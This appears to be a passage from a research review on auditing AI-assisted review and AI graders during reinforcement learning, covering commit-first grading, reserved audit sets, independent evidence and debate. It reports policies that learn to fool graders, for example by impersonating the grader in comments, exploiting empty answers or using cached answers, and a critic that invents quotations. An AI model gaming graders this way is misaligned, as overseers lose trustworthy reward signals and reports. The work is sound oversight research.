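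All these figures assume that the audited outputs are independent. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested AI code reviewers on eight pieces of code with planted defects, running each reviewer three times on each piece. A two-pass review found the defect in 22 of 24 attempts, and a single pass found it in 14. Treating the attempts as independent gave a p-value of 0.017, but the reviewers usually found a given defect every time or never. When Kwon treated each piece of code as one observation, the p-value rose to 0.0625, which was no longer significant.

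The same problem arises when an audit includes several answers to one prompt. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem. With that much correlation, eight answers carry about as much information as

$$\frac{8}{1+7\times0.53}\approx1.7$$

independent ones. Audits should therefore cover many different tasks, even if that means checking only one output from each.

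### When and where to audit

Testing the assistant before training does little to predict how it will perform later. One study in *Checking the Checkers* found that an AI grader without an answer key accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a stronger one. That study compared different models, but Wang's graders became similarly lenient within single training runs.

One audit during training may not be enough. In the experiments with two kinds of empty answer in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, the policy sometimes began to exploit the second kind soon after the first, with delays of 10, 20 and 130 training steps in three of the runs. A developer who audited only once and fixed what turned up could have missed the flaw that eventually became dominant.

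An average error rate can also hide a problem on hard tasks, where the AI graders in that study were exploited. Suppose a team approves 900 programs for easy tasks, 1% of them wrong, and 100 for hard tasks, 30% of them wrong. Overall, 3.9% are wrong, and the team would need to audit 76 programs at random to have a 95% chance of finding an error. Auditing nine of the programs for hard tasks would give the same chance. Separate error rates for each kind of task would also show whether errors were growing on hard tasks while the easy ones improved. The developer has to choose the categories beforehand, because searching through dozens afterwards will turn up some apparent changes by luck.

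### Keeping the audit out of the reward

Audits can also improve a policy if developers train on the results. Moya and colleagues' method computes the change to the policy that would make the errors found in audits less likely, removes any part that would alter the acceptance rate, and adds the rest to the normal training update. If the checker accepts every correct response, reducing accepted errors without lowering the acceptance rate must produce more correct responses.

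In the digit-replacement task, only 2.2% of responses were correct after ordinary training. Auditing every accepted response raised this to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The result is impressive, but the task was very simple, the audits were always right, and the method required far more auditing than most developers could afford to pay human experts to do.

Once an audit affects training, however, the policy can learn to satisfy it. If the auditors overlook certain bugs, training will favour those bugs just as it favours bugs in the team's joint blind spot, and a rising audit score will no longer be independent evidence of improvement. Using audit scores to choose between versions of a policy has a similar but weaker effect, because the winning version may have scored well partly by luck. A developer who wants to train on audits needs to reserve separate ones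 for measurement.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes this separation in a production system where AI models repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise a score. The models that proposed and reviewed changes never saw the reserved cases, and the system recorded only the overall pass rate on them. In one run with 100 cases, 81 for optimization and 19 reserved, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the optimization cases and 10.5 on the reserved ones. In smaller tests, the reserved set often had only four to eight cases, so each case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points and the score could show only gross failures.

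Wahi also planted cases that no honest system could pass, so a perfect score would be a sign of cheating. This caught an AI agent that had found cached answers. A developer could similarly plant known bugs in a human team's work to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. But planted bugs test only for mistakes that someone has thought of.

### Making the grader answer first

Zhou tested a commit-first rule for AI graders. The grader must write down its own answer before using the candidate answer, and it accepts the candidate answer only if the two match. The candidate answer stays visible throughout.

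After self-play, a Qwen3-4B grader told to recompute the answer and reject the candidate if unsure still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. With the commit-first rule, the same model accepted 1.2%, and Llama 3.1 accepted 3.5%. Zhou's explanation is that a grader checking a visible answer tends to favour it, even when told to work independently.

If the grader's answer really is independent, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems:

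$$\text{FPR}\le1-\text{solving accuracy}$$

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems, so the limit was about 7%. The 71.9% rate under the recompute prompt shows that the grader was not working independently there.

Zhou also rewarded the policy using a stricter version in which the grader solved each problem without seeing the candidate. The grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, so the rule prevented training from rewarding convincing errors. The policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

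The conditions were favourable because the grader was far better at the problems than the policy, which had its reasoning turned off. A developer with such a grader could train the policy on the grader's answers. The harder case is a policy better at the task than its reviewers. In Zhou's test of choosing among 16 programs, the rule reduced the gap between approval and accuracy from 37.8 to 22.7 points for a grader with 8 billion parameters. For a grader with 1.7 billion parameters, the gap grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points because most of that grader's own solutions were wrong.

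The rule also requires answers that someone can compare. It is easy to tell whether two numbers match, but two good essays or two correct programs can differ throughout. A reviewer could write down the important test cases before reading a program, then check whether it passes them. This might help human reviewers too, but Zhou tested only AI graders.

### When the grader makes the same mistake

Gozel (2026) argues in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* that the rule replaces one weakness with another. The experiment involved no training and no human reviewers. An AI model wrote 96 short Python programs in batches of eight, and the two highest-scoring programs from each batch guided the next. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from an AI grader, Claude Opus 4.8.

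One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. Without the commit-first rule, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in another scored highly but failed hidden tests. The winning program wrongly merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, and the grader cited the faulty line as a reason for the program's perfect score. With the rule, neither run had any such failures.

On a task about reading durations such as hours and minutes, the rule increased the number of high-scoring but faulty programs from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. The grader's solution accepted some badly formed inputs and passed only two thirds of the hidden checks. In one run, the programs ended up with exactly the same pass rate as the grader's solution, while their average score was 0.99.

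Gozel suggests asking a grader to solve sample tasks before relying on it, which cost at most about 15 pence per grader in the experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three and was much harder to fool. Neither solved the duration task. The check is sensible, but Opus's results suggest that the success on the interval task was partly luck, because Opus could easily have settled on one of its wrong solutions.

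Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, which creates a commercial interest in showing that they need assessment. The run records and hidden tests are public, which makes the results easier to check. The study is small, with four tasks, and the score and correctness could diverge on only two of them. Its central point also follows from Zhou's formula, since a grader that cannot solve a task gets little protection from the limit. The commit-first rule therefore shrinks the blind spot where the grader is competent, but elsewhere shifts it to the grader's own mistakes.

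### More reviewers or more evidence

A second reviewer who reads the same misleading material may repeat the first one's mistake. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of adding a reviewer from the effect of adding a source of evidence. In their simulations, AI agents proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing someone's access to a system. Each action had to pass two checks by small AI models. The first check always used the same data source as the agent, and the data was sometimes out of date. The researchers varied the second check's model and data. The table shows how many unsafe actions passed both checks.

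| Second check | Same source of data | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped much more than changing the model. The size of the effect depends on the simulation, which Zheng and colleagues built around outdated data. When every source was out of date and the model stayed the same, using an independent source only reduced the share of unsafe actions that passed from 87.4% to 80.5%. The lowest rate in the table came from a different model reading the independent source, but that combination also rejected 62.8% of safe actions.

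A follow-up test on questions about financial tables did not reproduce the benefit. One model rejected every answer. The other approved 17% of wrong answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. Zheng and colleagues concluded that better evidence helps only if the reviewer can understand it.

Reviewers could get independent evidence about a program by running it on new inputs, and about a summary by reading the original book. Reading the book would have exposed the mistaken marriage proposal in the *Pride and Prejudice* summary, which more reviewers of the same short extract would probably have accepted. Similarly, in Wahi's production records, an AI grader read and approved six changes that turned out to make performance worse when the system ran its tests. One of them lowered the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

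The source has to be independent of both the policy and the assistant. Tests that the policy writes for its own program may leave out the same cases that the program gets wrong. Human code reviewers seem aware of this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey in which 41.0% of respondents said that tests of the risky behaviour would be enough for them to approve a person's code, while 28.5% wanted to reason through all the critical cases themselves. For AI-written code, responses shifted towards reasoning through the cases themselves, and some respondents complained about superficial AI-generated tests. The survey asked reviewers what they need and did not measure how many bugs they find.

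Independent evidence can shrink the joint blind spot because it lets the team distinguish outputs that previously looked the same. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, quotations from search results helped human raters. But the experiment involved no training, and a policy might still learn to make claims for which a search finds misleading support.

### Retraining the assistant

If an audit finds the path-prefix bug, a developer can train the assistant to flag it. Reviewers will then reject more programs with the bug, and training the policy will make it rarer. This removes a known error from the joint blind spot, but the policy may start making another error that is still in it.

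*Which Loopholes Get Found?* simulated such a fix in four runs by adding a rule that rejected one kind of empty answer. In all four, the policy then exploited a different kind, which exposure correctly predicted in three. The fix therefore moved the problem, at least with AI graders that had many other flaws. But an assistant trained on one path-handling bug might also learn to notice related ones, which would shrink the blind spot.

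The assistant also has to convince its reviewers. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained an AI critic with the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn to persuade a fixed AI grader to reach the right verdict. A person might be easier to persuade, but a retrained assistant needs testing with its reviewers as well as on a list of bugs.

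Retraining also requires finding the errors first. A rare error could take thousands of random audits to find, and the assistant would probably need more than one example. None of these experiments retrained an assistant for human reviewers and then measured what those reviewers missed during further training.

### Debate

Retraining after each audit leaves the assistant a step behind the policy. In debate, the critic keeps learning alongside the policy and earns a reward when the grader rejects the policy's answer. In the same Google DeepMind study, a Gemini model learned to play both roles on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed Gemini model as the grader.

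Without a critic, the policy soon learned to fool the grader. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers contained comments that impersonated the grader or another participant. With a critic, the grader continued to tell right answers from wrong ones about as well for much longer. The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

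Slower training may explain some of the delay, because debate used a quarter of the usual learning rate and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. It less obviously explains the higher peak.

Debate can also create a new blind spot. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques that swayed the grader. Limits of up to 150 words controlled this but left less room to explain subtle errors. With a weaker grader, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the question. The study cites a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate improved accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the grader.

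In one preliminary result, fixed critics that did not train alongside the policy did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. This is relevant to AI-assisted review because the assistant is often a fixed model too, though a human reviewer might make better use of its critiques than the AI grader did.

The main result suggests that debate slows the search for errors that the grader misses, and it may remove some of them. The evidence from human studies is mixed and does not cover training. Early studies with human debaters and judges found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. A later one found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reported no documented case of a leading AI company using in production either debate or similar methods for extending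 human oversight.

### Stronger assistants

A more capable assistant should miss fewer errors, but people may also trust it more. In an earlier example, the assistant missed 24% of errors and the reviewer missed half of those, for a joint miss rate of 12%. Suppose a better assistant misses only 12%, but reviewers rely on it more and miss 80% of the errors it does not flag. Halving the assistant's miss rate then lowers the joint miss rate only from 12% to 9.6%. The remaining errors may also be harder for people to notice.

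This possibility is realistic, since the assisted raters in Shi and colleagues' study rarely corrected the AI model's mistakes. But the study did not compare weaker and stronger assistants, so it cannot show how reliance changes as assistants improve.

Shi and colleagues also tried choosing between the human and AI answers for each question. Choosing perfectly between the answers of unassisted people and Anthropic's Sonnet would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, from 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of datasets and methods, even the best-performing rules averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. The rules relied heavily on estimates of confidence, which did not reliably identify the model's mistakes. So people can know enough to correct an assistant even when the developer can't tell when to use that knowledge.

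An assistant need not be stronger than the policy. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that a weaker model's critiques could improve a stronger model's answers if the critiques were good. Its training method kept only the better critiques. The experiment measured how the stronger model responded to critiques, so it does not show whether they would help a human reviewer catch more errors.

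Better assistants probably shrink the joint blind spot on the outputs reviewers see at first. In Wang's experiments, more capable AI graders also tended to become lenient more slowly. No experiment described here compared weak and strong assistants while training a policy on human verdicts.

### Limiting optimization

A developer can also train less, either by stopping early or by increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, but this slows the growth of correct work as well as the spread of errors that reviewers miss. In the worked example of a hard task, reducing the strength of selection from 5 to 2 lowers the share of outputs that are wrong but approved from 53% to 43%, and the share that are correct from 38% to 24%.

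Moya and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind, if it uses only the policy and the checker's verdicts, cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct responses. Those inputs do not show which accepted responses are wrong. In one of their simulations, accepted errors still increased under a form of regularization that discourages sharp changes in the reward.

Limits on optimization are still easy to apply, and they give a developer time to find problems before they spread. But they don't reduce the range of errors that human reviewers and their AI assistants miss together. The studies of these limits discussed here used reward models or automated checkers, not verdicts from AI-assisted reviewers.

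The best time to stop training depends on when the harm from missed errors begins to outweigh the gains. The developer cannot identify that point from approval figures, but could do so by repeating a hidden audit often enough and stopping when the number of wrong but approved outputs began to rise. Because the audit would have helped to choose the final policy, the developer would need fresh cases to measure how good that policy was.
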